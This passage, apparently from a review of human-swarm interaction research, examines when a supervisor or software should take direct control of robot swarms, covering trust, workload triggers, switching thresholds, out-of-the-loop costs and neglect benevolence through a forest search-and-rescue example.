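But a person who is wrong can do equal harm. In one of their examples, the operator learns that the area around the hub will soon be dangerous and places a beacon to draw the robots away. If the beacon is too weak, the swarm may settle on an attractive site that is still in the danger area. If it is too strong, the robots search only around the beacon and miss the best safe site. A swarm is valuable partly because no single failure can ruin it, but an operator with complete control becomes a single point of failure.

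Crandall and colleagues therefore recommend shared control, in which the swarm treats a person's input as one more piece of information. In their design, robots sometimes ignore a beacon, every beacon expires, and the person has to wait before placing another. These limits prevent a distracted operator from leaving the swarm stuck in one place, but they also slow down an operator who is right. At the forest console, for example, a supervisor who has just heard from the hiker's sister would not want half the drones to ignore her input.

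The trade-off between influence and robustness is plausible, but Crandall and colleagues drew its curves as hypotheses and tested no people. In *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Ashcraft (2019) tested software that adjusted how much influence the operator had. It seemed to work with simulated human input but failed with real people. This is a good reason to be careful with findings from simulated operators, including those of Grosh and Goodrich.

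Experiments with other tasks also suggest that human influence helps up to a point. In *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, a simulated swarm searching for targets could either spread out by its own algorithm or go to points that a person chose. Some human influence helped in complex environments, but too much lowered performance. Robinson and colleagues compared search and rescue missions that used robot teams rather than swarms, and also found that some interventions helped and others did harm.

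Improving a swarm's own decisions can reduce how much a person needs to influence it. *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021) describes an experiment in which one person supervised four simulated collectives, each trying to choose the best of several targets. Collectives like these tend to favour targets that are easy to evaluate, even when a better one is harder to reach. A new decision rule corrected for this bias. Without a person, it was slower than the original rule but 57% more accurate on difficult decisions. With a person supervising, it was 25% more accurate on those decisions and needed less human influence.

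Both percentages compare one decision rule with another, so neither measures the benefit of having a supervisor. The gain may be smaller with a person present because supervisors were already correcting some of the original rule's mistakes. If so, the better rule left them fewer mistakes to correct, and supervisors who intervene less have more time to watch the rest of the mission.

### Trust and the wish to take control

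People's willingness to leave a swarm alone depends partly on trust. *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared three levels of autonomy in a simulated flock searching for targets. At the manual level, a person chose the flock's heading and changed it as needed. At the fully autonomous level, a search algorithm set the heading while the person watched. At the mixed level, control passed between the person and the algorithm when performance declined.

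Trust corresponded better to performance among people who only watched. Nam and colleagues took this as a sign of better situation awareness at higher levels of autonomy, and noted that it contradicted earlier work. It also conflicts with the common concern that passive monitoring makes people lose track of what is happening. People who aren't choosing headings may have more attention left for judging how well the swarm is doing. However, the flock had a single simple task and was probably easier to watch than 40 drones reporting unclear images over a forest.

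Even so, people preferred the lower levels of autonomy, and they tended to change the level when their trust in the swarm was low. So a preference for control is poor evidence that control improves the result. In Kolling's experiment, participants on open ground would have scored higher if they had given no commands.

"Manual" control in this study still meant steering the whole flock with one heading, which is different from flying a single robot. Like Kolling's experiment, the study varied how much a person intervened but did not separate operators from supervisors.

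Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020) later trained a model to predict operators' trust from their behaviour, in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*. Its prediction error was lower than an existing model's by up to 39.6% under manual control, 36.5% under mixed control and 28.8% under full autonomy. The improvement may have been smallest under full autonomy because a person who only watches gives the model few actions to learn from. That would be a problem at the forest console, where a supervisor who has stopped trusting the drones may show no sign of it until she takes manual control.

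## Who decides when a person takes or gives up direct control

In some designs, the supervisor decides when to take direct control, so if she stops trusting the drones, she can take one over by hand. In others, software monitors the mission and decides when a person should steer and when the swarm should take over again. Researchers usually describe such a switch as a change in the swarm's level of autonomy. In an example from Hussein and colleagues, a swarm patrols a set of checkpoints, and its level of autonomy depends on how many robots a person is steering.

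Hussein and Abbass use a classification by Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, which has three arrangements:

- In adaptable control, the person decides when to change the level of autonomy.
- In adaptive control, the software decides.
- In mixed initiative, the person and the software share the decision.

Some papers call adaptable control "adjustable", which is harder to confuse with "adaptive".

### When the person decides

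Adaptable control is usually easier to build than adaptive control. According to Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation Invoking And Revoking*, it also gives people a stronger sense of control and makes them more willing to accept the system. They can act on information that no sensor can detect, such as what the hiker's sister said on the phone. The swarm that Thales demonstrated in 2024 used adaptable control. According to Macey (2024), in *Thales Demos Drone Swarms with Different Levels of Autonomy*, the people controlling it could set its autonomy to suit each phase of a mission.

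The main drawback is that deciding when to switch adds work when the person is already busy. A supervisor with eight unclear images waiting would benefit a lot from handing some work to the swarm, but has little time to think about it. Hussein and colleagues add that the decision can depend on things like emotional stress. Some people lose time by restricting the automation too tightly, while others restrict it so little that it may stop doing what they intended.

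People may also keep work they would do better to hand over. Rusnock describes a study by Tattersall and Fairclough in which a quarter of the participants never switched the automation on, even when their workload was high. In Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues' *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, participants did several tasks at once, including a tracking task that could be manual or automatic. Those who could choose the mode used automatic only 7% of the time on average. Those who did use it reported a higher workload and performed worse than those who stayed mostly in manual mode. Bailey and colleagues blamed the effort of monitoring one's own performance and deciding when to switch, although people who were already struggling may also have been more likely to switch to automatic.

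This reluctance is not universal. Sauer and colleagues, whom Rusnock also cites, found that people chose more automation under stress and kept it on after the stress passed. None of these experiments used a swarm.

### When the software decides

With adaptive control, the person does not have to decide when to switch. In experiments by Bailey and colleagues, software switched the tracking task according to participants' brain activity. These participants performed better and reported a lower workload than people who did their own switching.

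So did "yoked" groups, in which each participant typically receives a pattern of switches recorded from somebody else. This suggests much of the benefit came from not having to decide, rather than from switching at the right moment.

The main argument against adaptive control is that the software can take a task away from someone who wants to keep it, or give it back when they are not ready.

### When they share the decision

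In a mixed-initiative system, the software can propose or make a change in who has control, and the person can ask for one or override the software's choice. This makes use of the person's knowledge while letting the software act when the person is too busy. Designers need a rule for when the two disagree.

*On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) compared all three arrangements in a simulated wilderness rescue. Participants had 200 robotic searchers and ten minutes to find five missing people. The searchers could sweep a wide area quickly or search a small one closely. Items from each missing person's backpack lay nearby among hundreds of irrelevant objects, and participants had to sort what the searchers found.

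Under adaptive control, some searchers began a close search whenever the participant recognised an item from a backpack. Under adaptable control, the participant had to order each close search. Under mixed initiative, either the searchers or the participant could start one.

In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the arrangement made no significant difference to the main task. The second, with 18 participants, used slower searchers with weaker sensors, so human guidance mattered more. Mixed initiative had the highest probability of success, about 57%, followed by adaptable control and then adaptive control. This measure combined the chance that a missing person was in the area searched with the chance that a searcher would detect them. The number of people found was the same under mixed initiative and adaptable control, and significantly lower under adaptive control.

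Mixed initiative also took less management. Under adaptable control, searchers stood idle 18% of the time because they were waiting for orders.

The poor result for adaptive control is hard to interpret because participants in that condition could not direct where the robots searched or decide when to switch. Hardin and Goodrich also studied semi-independent robots rather than a swarm, and participants assigned the robots areas and destinations instead of steering them by hand. The clearest lesson is that robots should be able to keep working while they wait for a person, which would help under any of the three arrangements.

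### Measuring the mission, the swarm and the person

Hussein and Abbass outline a mixed-initiative system for swarms that works in a cycle. It measures the situation, combines the measurements, proposes a level of autonomy and reconciles this proposal with what the person wants. It then changes the tasks or the display and notifies the person.

*Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022), a later version of the 2018 survey by Hussein and colleagues, gives an example of much of this cycle. After an earthquake, a person with a drone guides a swarm of ground vehicles that find victims and carry them to collection points. The person decides which areas to search first and identifies victims in the images, while the vehicles plan their own paths.

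The 2018 survey sorts the measurements into five classes of indicator, whose initials spell MICAH.

| Class of indicator | What it measures | Example after the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | Progress, and the time and resources it takes | Rate of collecting victims |
| Interaction | Whether the person's involvement is productive | Change in performance after the person intervenes |
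| Mission complexity | The demands the mission places on the person | Number of requests for help from the swarm |
| Automation level | How well the swarm copes by itself | Collisions and vehicles left behind |
| Human cognitive state | Workload, fatigue and attention | Estimated workload |

An indicator is a measurement, and a trigger is a change that prompts the system to switch. Karen Feigh and colleagues had already sorted triggers into five classes: the person at the controls, the system, the environment, the task or mission, and time and place. In the forest, the corresponding triggers might be a tired supervisor, a series of near-collisions, fog, a second missing walker, and the drones' arrival at the tree line.

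The interaction class is a useful addition for swarms because people sometimes make a swarm perform worse. Before giving a person control, the system therefore needs evidence both that the swarm is performing poorly and that this person's help is working.

### From measurements to a switch

In the earthquake example, the vehicles enter a narrow corridor full of obstacles, where they collect fewer victims and take longer over each task. The system can detect a problem from these figures but can't identify its cause. Because collisions and stragglers are also increasing, it identifies the swarm's path planning as the problem.

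An expert could write rules for combining the indicators, but the number of rules grows quickly. If each of the five classes had a single indicator that could be low, medium or high, there would be $3^5 = 243$ combinations. Software could instead learn from simulated missions, though people might then find its decisions harder to understand.

When the system proposes that the person take over path planning, it should also consider what will happen afterwards. Hussein and Abbass warn that letting the swarm take over a demanding, fast-changing task relieves the person now but may make the task very hard to take back.

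The earthquake example is adaptive, so the software makes the switch without asking. A mixed-initiative system must first reconcile its proposal with the person's preference. Hussein and Abbass suggest that a negotiation procedure could weigh both throughout the mission, or that the software could influence the decision only when time is very short, with the person deciding at all other times. They do not specify how the negotiation would work.

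Once the system selects a change, the person in the example receives a more detailed display and controls for the whole swarm and for individual vehicles. Sometimes changing the display may be enough. If the supervisor in the forest is missing alerts, the software could make them larger without changing anyone's controls.

When control changes, the person has to know what is different. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Manage Communications Between Humans and Artificial Agents*, Vaidyanath, Georgila and Traum give a simulated drone swarm a virtual "spokesperson" that works with a person during a wildfire evacuation. Such a spokesperson could explain which drones the person now controls and why.

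In the earthquake example, the person helps the vehicles get through the corridor. The person's workload then exceeds the safe limit, and the system returns path planning to the swarm. The example illustrates a proposed design, and the 2022 paper leaves testing it to future work.

### Evidence on triggers

Much of the evidence on triggers for switching control comes from air traffic control. Hussein and Abbass report that Brian Hilburn found automation benefited controllers' mental workload most when workload itself triggered it. The system kept workload from falling too low in light traffic or rising too high in heavy traffic.

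Abbass and colleagues, also working on air traffic control, compared workload estimates based on brain signals, on cues about the task's complexity, and on both. Participants found the task less complex and thought they performed better when the system used brain signals alone. Adding the task cues did not help, perhaps because the system combined the two measures badly. Both results are encouraging for workload triggers, but they come from air traffic control, where aircraft do not flock and the controller's task differs from supervising a swarm.

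One measure based on brain signals, which Hussein and colleagues propose for swarms, is the engagement index:

$$\text{engagement} = 20 \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \theta}$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\theta$ are the strengths of brain activity in three frequency bands. In a laboratory tracking task, participants whose index controlled the switching performed better and reported a lower workload than control groups.

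However, a threshold that suits one person may be wrong for another. Rusnock cites a study by Wilson and Russell in which help with a drone task improved performance by 50% when its timing was based on the individual's own measurements and by 35% when it was based on the group's average.

Triggers that don't require sensors on the body also have problems. A rule that reacts to an event, such as the arrival of a third unclear image, is simple but doesn't measure whether the particular operator is coping. Errors show that someone is not coping, but only after the damage has begun. They also don't show whether the person is overloaded or bored, and giving more work to the swarm would make boredom worse.

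### How high to set the threshold

Rusnock and Geiger (2013), in *The Impact Of Adaptive Automation Invoking Thresholds On Cognitive Workload*, used a simulation to study the workload threshold at which automation should switch on. They found that the automation's effect on workload and situation awareness depended on both the threshold and the amount of work.

Rusnock simulated a person who looked for threats in video from a ground vehicle and for changes on a map. Automation took over the map task when the person's workload score reached a threshold. Before Rusnock added the automation, the model's predictions had correlated at over 0.9 with workload ratings from real participants.

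Raising the threshold made the automation switch on later, which generally increased workload but also made the person more aware of the map. In the busiest version of one scenario, however, the person did not spend more time watching the map despite the extra workload.

Results varied little for thresholds from 10 to 24 or from 25 to 40, but they changed sharply between 24 and 25. A designer who raised the threshold from 10 to 20 might conclude that it hardly mattered, then change the person's job by raising it to 25.

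The exact numbers apply only to this simulation. The finding about awareness also depends on Rusnock's measure, which excluded all time under automation from the time spent watching the map. A real person might still glance at the map while the automation was running.

### Tests with swarms

There is less evidence from swarms, and some of it also replaces the person with a model. Xu and Song (2021), in *Mixed Initiative Balance of Human-Swarm Teaming in Surveillance via Reinforcement learning*, simulated a drone swarm and a human supervisor monitoring an area together. Separate formulas represented the supervisor's workload, situation awareness and trust, and each affected the others. The software used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, to balance the work between the supervisor and the swarm.

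In a student presentation on the paper, Scheiner and Ferderer (2023) explain that the software chose its actions according to the modelled trust and adjusted the drones' thrust. The swarm had to reach six checkpoints, and without learning, trust varied widely from one to the next. Xu and Song report that the learning system could balance workload in a way that improved performance.

This shows that such software can learn to manage a simulated supervisor, but not that real people would trust it or that their workload would follow the same formulas. The title calls the system "mixed initiative", but the simulated supervisor cannot refuse a change, so the system is closer to adaptive control as Hussein and Abbass define it.

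*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how a person's workload can change abruptly when robots join or leave a mission, considering both the size and the direction of the change in swarm size. If ten drones are about to join the forest search, software could detect this before the supervisor's heart rate responds, and then delay their arrival or prepare to take over some work. The study does not address who should control the switch.

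Barca notes that researchers test most methods of human-swarm interaction in simulation or with only a few robots. The case for mixed initiative with a large swarm therefore rests mainly on reasoning and evidence from other systems.

### Why one threshold is not enough

Suppose the software at the forest console estimates the supervisor's workload every ten seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. She is better than the software at flying drones under branches, so she normally does the close inspections by hand. When her workload rises above 70, the swarm takes over the inspections, which lowers her workload by 25 points.

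With a single workload threshold of 70, the software returns the inspections to the operator as soon as her workload is at or below it. If a run of unclear images raises her workload to 75, the swarm takes over the inspections and her next reading is 50. The software then returns the inspections, which raises her workload to 75 again.

A second, lower threshold prevents this. The swarm still takes over the inspections when her workload rises above 70, but gives them back only when it falls below 40. The table shows both designs during the same minute. After 50 seconds, the number of unclear images falls, so her workload would be 60 if she were also doing the inspections.

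| Seconds | One threshold: reading | Who flies next | Two thresholds: reading | Who flies next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | Supervisor | 65 | Supervisor |
| 10 | 75 | Swarm | 75 | Swarm |
| 20 | 50 | Supervisor | 50 | Swarm |
| 30 | 75 | Swarm | 50 | Swarm |
| 40 | 50 | Supervisor | 50 | Swarm |
| 50 | 60 | Supervisor | 35 | Supervisor |
| 60 | 60 | Supervisor | 60 | Supervisor |

With one threshold, control changes hands four times in 30 seconds, possibly while a drone is among the branches. With two, it changes hands once in each direction. Let $U$ be the upper threshold, $L$ the lower one and $r$ the relief from handing over the task. To avoid flipping, the gap between the thresholds must be larger than the relief:

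$$U - L > r$$

In this example, the upper threshold is 70 and the lower is 40, a gap of 30, and handing over the task reduces workload by 25. If the lower threshold were 50, the gap would be only 20. A workload of 72 would fall to 47 after the handover, below the lower threshold, and the software would immediately return the task.

The spare five points also allow for small errors in the readings, but larger errors could still cause a needless switch. The software could take readings less often or require the swarm to keep a task for a minimum time, but either would slow its response when the situation really changed.

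Rusnock warns that rapid switching can confuse people and make them distrust the system. Rapid switching can also disturb the swarm, because, as Hussein and colleagues note, a swarm needs time to settle between instructions.

Rusnock also simulated different ways of switching automation off. Keeping it on for a set time was better for reducing workload, while switching it off at a separate threshold was better for maintaining situation awareness. The forest team might therefore prefer a threshold if the supervisor needs to stay familiar with the inspections, and a set time if she mainly needs a rest from them.

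### Software that overrules the person

Even with well-chosen thresholds, the software might take control of the drone from the supervisor just as she recognises a rucksack through the leaves. Her workload is high because she has found something important, but the workload score doesn't show the reason. If this happens often, she may switch the system off.

Physiological measurements can differ from how an operator feels and from each other. Rusnock cites an experiment in which people reported less workload as automation increased, but their heart rate did not change. In another, heart rate recovered during eight-minute rests but blood pressure did not. Software that relied on heart rate alone might return a task before the operator felt ready.

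One option is for the software to ask the person before changing who has control, or to announce the change and allow a veto. Rusnock reports that Liu and colleagues compared software that waited for approval before processing items with software that went ahead unless the person objected within 15 seconds, and found no significant difference in performance or workload. This is weak evidence that asking first does little harm, but deciding whether to veto the processing of an item is simpler than deciding whether to veto losing control of a drone.

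The software could also remind the person to reconsider the level of autonomy, or require them to change it but let them choose the new level. Sauer and colleagues tried both every five minutes. People used more automation when they had to make a change than when they were only reminded, and they performed slightly better. But a forced choice every five minutes would be a nuisance during an inspection, so the timing would need to depend on events in the search.

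Arciszewski and colleagues proposed "working agreements", in which people decide beforehand how much the software may do for each type of task. For routine sorting, the software might be allowed to do anything from suggesting options to acting and then reporting what it did. For firing a weapon, it could at most recommend an option and leave the person to carry it out. This lets people make much of the decision about authority at a calmer time, but the agreement may not fit an unforeseen situation.

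Other designs reduce the surprise. In Rusnock's simulation, automation never switched on between a person noticing a change and pressing the button to report it. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, describe software for military helicopters that behaves like an extra crew member and adjusts its help to the crew's workload and their present and future tasks. They implemented it in a helicopter simulator, so its value for swarms is still uncertain.

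Mixed initiative further safeguards the person's authority by letting them override the software. But in Hardin and Goodrich's rescue simulation, people often wasted the searchers' time by overriding their choices, for example by sending distant searchers when closer ones were free.

A drawback of giving the software authority only in emergencies is that the person is in charge most of the time but loses that authority when a surprise could do the most harm. This may still be right if the person is too overloaded to respond and a drone is about to hit someone, but it is much harder to justify for an inspection that can wait.

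The rescue team could combine several of these ideas. The software might send drones to inspect open ground whenever the supervisor is busy, but ask before taking over a drone that she is flying. If she did not answer, it would leave her in control of the drone, keep the alert from the ridge at the front of her screen and send a copy to the leader of the party on foot.

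## What it costs to move between supervision and direct control

Whether the person or the software starts a change of control, the person has to catch up, first with the drone she takes over and later with the other 39. Research on automation gives good reason to doubt that people can "seamlessly transition" between roles, as Steane and colleagues put it, without losing much time or harming the search, although much of this research concerns aircraft and small robot teams rather than swarms.

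### From watching to flying

People who have only monitored an automatic system tend to notice its failures late and take over badly, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* attributes it to a loss of situation awareness and manual skill. Situation awareness can be lost within a single shift, while manual skill presumably takes longer to fade. A supervisor who flew by hand yesterday may therefore still not know which way a drone is facing. Even a supervisor who knows exactly where the drone is may steer it into a branch after a year without flying.

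Endsley and Kiris studied the loss of situation awareness in 1995. People made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do next. People lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing, since a person who is shown a decision has less reason to think through the facts behind it.

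Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, varied which parts of a fast-changing control task the computer did. While the computer was working, the 30 participants benefited most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

A swarm has to carry out its own actions, so a designer can't keep the supervisor in practice by leaving the flying to her, but could leave her more of the decisions. For this reason, many researchers have assumed that a medium degree of automation is the best compromise, but *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the evidence as mixed.

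In the forest, the supervisor also takes over only one drone while the rest keep flying. She has less to take over than someone whose whole system has failed, but she needs to know about that specific drone, and a supervisor who thinks about the swarm as a whole may know little about any one member. *Effects of automation on situation awareness in controlling robot teams* (2011) reviews experiments in which software took over path planning for a team of searching robots. People became better at detecting targets and marking their locations, but the timing of their actions suggested a small decline in their awareness of where the robots were. The better search results are worth that decline until someone has to control one of the robots directly.

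### Four hours with little to do

A supervisor can gradually stop monitoring a system even though its settings still place them on the loop. For example, in 2009 the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew about 150 miles past their destination, Minneapolis-St. Paul, with working controls in front of them the whole time.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-hour simulation of this kind of work. Each participant supervised several unmanned vehicles that divided the work among themselves, sometimes imperfectly. The vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, or about 24, 12 or 8 times in four hours. If we assume each input took 15 seconds, the busiest participants had something to do for only six of the 240 minutes.

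Participants became less able to keep their attention on the task as the hours passed, and were distracted for almost half the time overall. Their reaction times to events the system generated still generally fell. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The second-best did only 1% worse despite being distracted for almost a third of it, because he checked back often enough to help the automation when necessary. Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

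The result is encouraging, but it depends on the system alerting the operator when it needs help. An operator who looks up at every alert can safely read a newspaper in between. At the forest console, the most serious failure might be a drone that misclassifies the hiker as a warm rock and moves on, which would trigger no alert. Only a person who happened to be looking at the image could catch the error.

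Researchers disagree about why monitoring dulls attention, and *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) sets out two explanations. Hancock blamed the typical laboratory display, which bores people and makes them feel they have no control. Displays in real workplaces may not have these faults. Warm and his colleagues thought the problem would persist however good the display was, because automation turns active controllers into monitors. The rescue team needs a better screen if Hancock is right, but if Warm is right it needs to give the supervisor something to do. Letting her fly a drone now and then might help, and would probably keep up her manual skill too, though perhaps not her awareness of the whole search.

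### What a switch costs

People lose time when they switch tasks, even when they are fully alert. Squire and Parasuraman (2010) measured this in *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision*, using a simulated game of capture the flag in which each participant supervised four or eight partly autonomous robots. Participants took longer when they chose to switch to a different kind of action than when they repeated the same one. Switching also took longer when the robots' level of automation was high than when it was low.

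The second finding fits the out-of-the-loop problem, since people who had been doing less of the work took longer to change what they were doing. Automation that makes supervision easier may therefore make it harder to switch to another role. The number of robots did not affect how long a switch took, which suggests that participants spent the time changing from one task to another rather than reviewing the whole team. However, eight robots are far fewer than 40, and participants were switching between kinds of command rather than taking manual control with a joystick.

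Earlier experiments with the same game, called RoboFlag, suggest that people should not stay at one level of command, even if switching has drawbacks. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) gave participants a simple version of Playbook, the system of ready-made plays. Participants faced an opponent with the same number of robots, and could give their own robots a play, send them to waypoints by hand, or do both.

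In the first experiment, the interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent was unpredictably aggressive or defensive. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, though their workload rose slightly. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract the commands were and whether a play could go to one robot or several. The more flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight.

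A likely reason is that flexibility adds work, because the person has to choose how to command the robots before commanding them. This is compatible with Squire and Parasuraman's finding that the burden of a switch is the same with eight robots as with four. More robots can mean more occasions to choose, so the total burden can grow even if the burden of each switch does not. The experiments with mixed-granularity interfaces also favoured a free choice of commands, and they too used no more than eight robots.

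Switching also affects the robots left behind. Hussein and colleagues consider both how a robot's performance declines while nobody attends to it and its interaction efficiency, meaning how its performance improves once someone returns. A robot that declines slowly can look safe to leave, but if it also recovers slowly, the person who returns to it must wait longer for its performance to improve.

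### A swarm that is still settling

Unlike an independent robot, a swarm can perform better if its operator leaves it alone for a while after a command, because its robots need time to respond to each other. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) called this "neglect benevolence" in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined the idea formally. They proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems and gave a method for calculating the best moment for the next command. Suppose an operator sends a swarm towards one goal and then wants it to reach a second. Let $T(t)$ be the total time from the first command until the swarm reaches the second goal, if the second command arrives after $t$ seconds. There is neglect benevolence if, for some $t$ greater than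 zero,

$$T(t) < T(0)$$

The wait counts towards $T(t)$, so the swarm has to save more time than the operator spends waiting.

Suppose the forest drones are 10 metres apart and the supervisor tells them to spread out to 50 metres, then immediately realises that 30 metres would be better. Each second, the drones close a tenth of the difference between their current spacing and their target, so they move quickly when the difference is large and slowly when it is small. They count as having arrived once their spacing is between 29 and 31 metres.

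| Second command sent after | Spacing at that moment | Total time to reach 30 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 metres | 29 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 26 metres | 18 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 31 metres | 7 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 45 metres | 46 seconds |

If the operator corrects the mistake at once, the drones slow down as they approach 30 metres and take 29 seconds to get there. If she waits seven seconds, the mistaken command carries them there at a higher speed, and the correction only has to hold them at that distance. If she waits 20 seconds, they have already gone well past 30 metres.

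Waiting is not always better, though. If she had wanted the drones only 5 metres apart, correcting the command immediately would have taken 16 seconds, while correcting it after seven seconds would have taken 38 in total, because the first command was moving them the wrong way. The best moment depends on where the swarm is, where it is going and where the person wants it next. It also depends on how a command reaches the robots. *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* cites research in which such factors changed the speed at which a swarm settled by a factor of up to a thousand. A fixed wait, such as ten seconds between commands, could therefore be far too long or far too short, depending on the swarm.

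A command can also come too late. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated a honeybee-like swarm in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*. The weaker of their two kinds of beacon attracted only robots that were out exploring. Few robots explored once the swarm began gathering support for particular sites, so the beacon had most of its effect early on. A supervisor who spent that period flying one robot would return to a swarm that barely responded to the beacon.

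### Walker's experiment with delay

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker and colleagues looked for neglect benevolence in real users while studying communication delay. Twenty-one people guided 40 simulated robots around an open area of 100 by 100 metres to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so keeping the swarm together was important.

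Participants could stop the robots or give them a heading. Each robot received the heading with its own random error, then corrected the error by averaging with its neighbours every two seconds. Each new heading brought new errors, so the averaging had to start again. Another command kept the swarm connected by making robots spread out if they were too close and draw together if they were too far apart, but it disturbed the averaging.

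Each participant worked under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the robots' positions took 10 seconds to come back, so participants saw no response for 20 seconds. The third had the same delay, but the display drew a pale shadow ahead of each robot to show where it would be if it kept its speed and heading until the next command reached it.

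| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Heading commands | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The connectivity score is zero if the swarm has split into separate groups and rises as the links between robots increase. With a delay, people gave fewer heading commands, and the swarm had longer to settle and stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues took this as considerable support for neglect benevolence.

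The experiment supports only part of the idea. The better-connected swarms found fewer targets, presumably because the delay hurt the search more than the extra cohesion helped it. People also waited because they could not see what was happening, not because they judged that the swarm needed time. A stronger test would have made people wait between commands with no delay on the link. The experiment does show that frequent commands can make a swarm less cohesive, which is a problem for a supervisor who returns from direct control and sends several corrections in a row.

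Some participants let the robots agree on a heading, which made the swarm easier to aim. Others often used the spacing command, which let the swarm cover more ground but led to larger errors in direction. Both groups found about the same number of targets, so a supervisor can reasonably choose either strategy depending on the task.

The delay matters even more for manual flight. If a drone moves at 2 metres per second and the pilot cannot see a command's effect for 20 seconds, the drone travels 40 metres in the meantime. Flying by hand under branches would be unworkable with that delay, and the supervisor would do better to give the drone a destination and let it find the way.

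### Eighty seconds at the forest console

Even a short inspection shows the costs of moving from supervision to direct control and back. The times below are assumptions, and the radio link has no noticeable delay. The supervisor is alert, has flown recently and starts with a good understanding of the search.

| Seconds | The supervisor | The other 39 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Selects the drone by the lake | Continue searching |
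| 3 | Receives its video and controls | Continue searching |
| 15 | Has worked out its height, heading and battery level, and starts down | Its neighbours begin to turn with it |
| 31 | Is steering between two branches | One reports a warm patch on the ridge |
| 52 | Sees a deer and returns the drone to its software | Several have left their places |
| 60 | Finds the ridge alert among the new messages | The neighbours start to spread out again |
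| 80 | Has worked out which drone is best placed and sends it down | One descends over the ridge |

During the inspection, the operator spends 80 seconds away from supervising the search but flies the drone for only 37 of them. She spends the other 43 seconds getting familiar with the drone and then catching up on the rest of the search. If she did ten such inspections in an hour, she would spend over seven minutes switching between the two jobs.

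Meanwhile the ridge alert waits for 49 seconds. At 5 metres per second, each of the other 39 drones flies 400 metres during her absence, for a total of 15.6 kilometres. Most of that flying may be useful, because the drones search on their own. But she is responsible for whether they are searching the right places, and she has not checked this while she was away.

A shorter flight would not shorten the first 15 seconds, so switching takes up a larger share of a brief inspection. A longer flight would leave her more to catch up on afterwards. If she had spent the previous two hours watching a map with little activity, she might need much longer than the 12 seconds allowed here to find out where the drone was and which way it faced.

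Neglect benevolence also becomes a practical problem at the moment of return. At 60 seconds the ridge looks badly covered, and she may want to order the whole swarm to spread out. But the neighbours are already going back, and a new command could restart the averaging. Sending a single drone down to the warm patch deals with the urgent part and gives the others time to settle, provided they don't follow it too.

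### Helping the person catch up

The predictive display in Walker's experiment is one of the better-supported aids. Results with it were not significantly different from those with no delay. But the experiment had only 21 participants, and on average they still found one target fewer than with no delay, so this doesn't prove that the display removed the whole effect of the delay. The display also relied on robots moving in straight lines at a constant speed, and drones dodging trees would be harder to predict.

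Displays can also show whether a swarm has settled. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked people to change a swarm's shape and compared when they acted with the best possible timing. People learned to come close to the best timing, and displays that showed what the robots were converging on could improve their performance. But according to Li and colleagues, they still almost always acted too early. For practical use, Hussein and colleagues suggest estimating how settled a swarm is from the time since the last command, how well its direction matches the one ordered and how closely it is holding together. The forest map might show the lake drones in a paler colour until they had regained their places.

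Software that goes further and recommends actions has a poorer record. Li and colleagues offered 11 of their 21 participants a program to help them guide ten simulated robots past obstacles. The participant chose how long each behaviour should last, and the program could then work out the best sequence of behaviours. These 11 participants used it for only a quarter of their sequences on average. It took up to eight seconds to produce a sequence and sometimes sent the robots towards a goal with an obstacle in the way. Frequent users found shorter paths, but the group as a whole did no better than the ten participants without the program.

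Advice about which robot to attend to next has failed too, even when following it would have improved the result. Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014), in *Task switching and cognitively compatible guidance for control of multiple robots*, suggest that people may switch less well when they did not choose to switch. This would help explain why people in an earlier experiment did better with the full list of robots needing help than with one request at a time. So after an inspection, the supervisor should probably see all the unanswered alerts, with the most urgent marked, and pick one herself.

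Alerts can regain the attention of a supervisor who has drifted during a long watch. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant supervised simulated vehicles for two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted for much of the time but may not suit those who could concentrate for long periods, so a team would have to adapt alerts to each supervisor.

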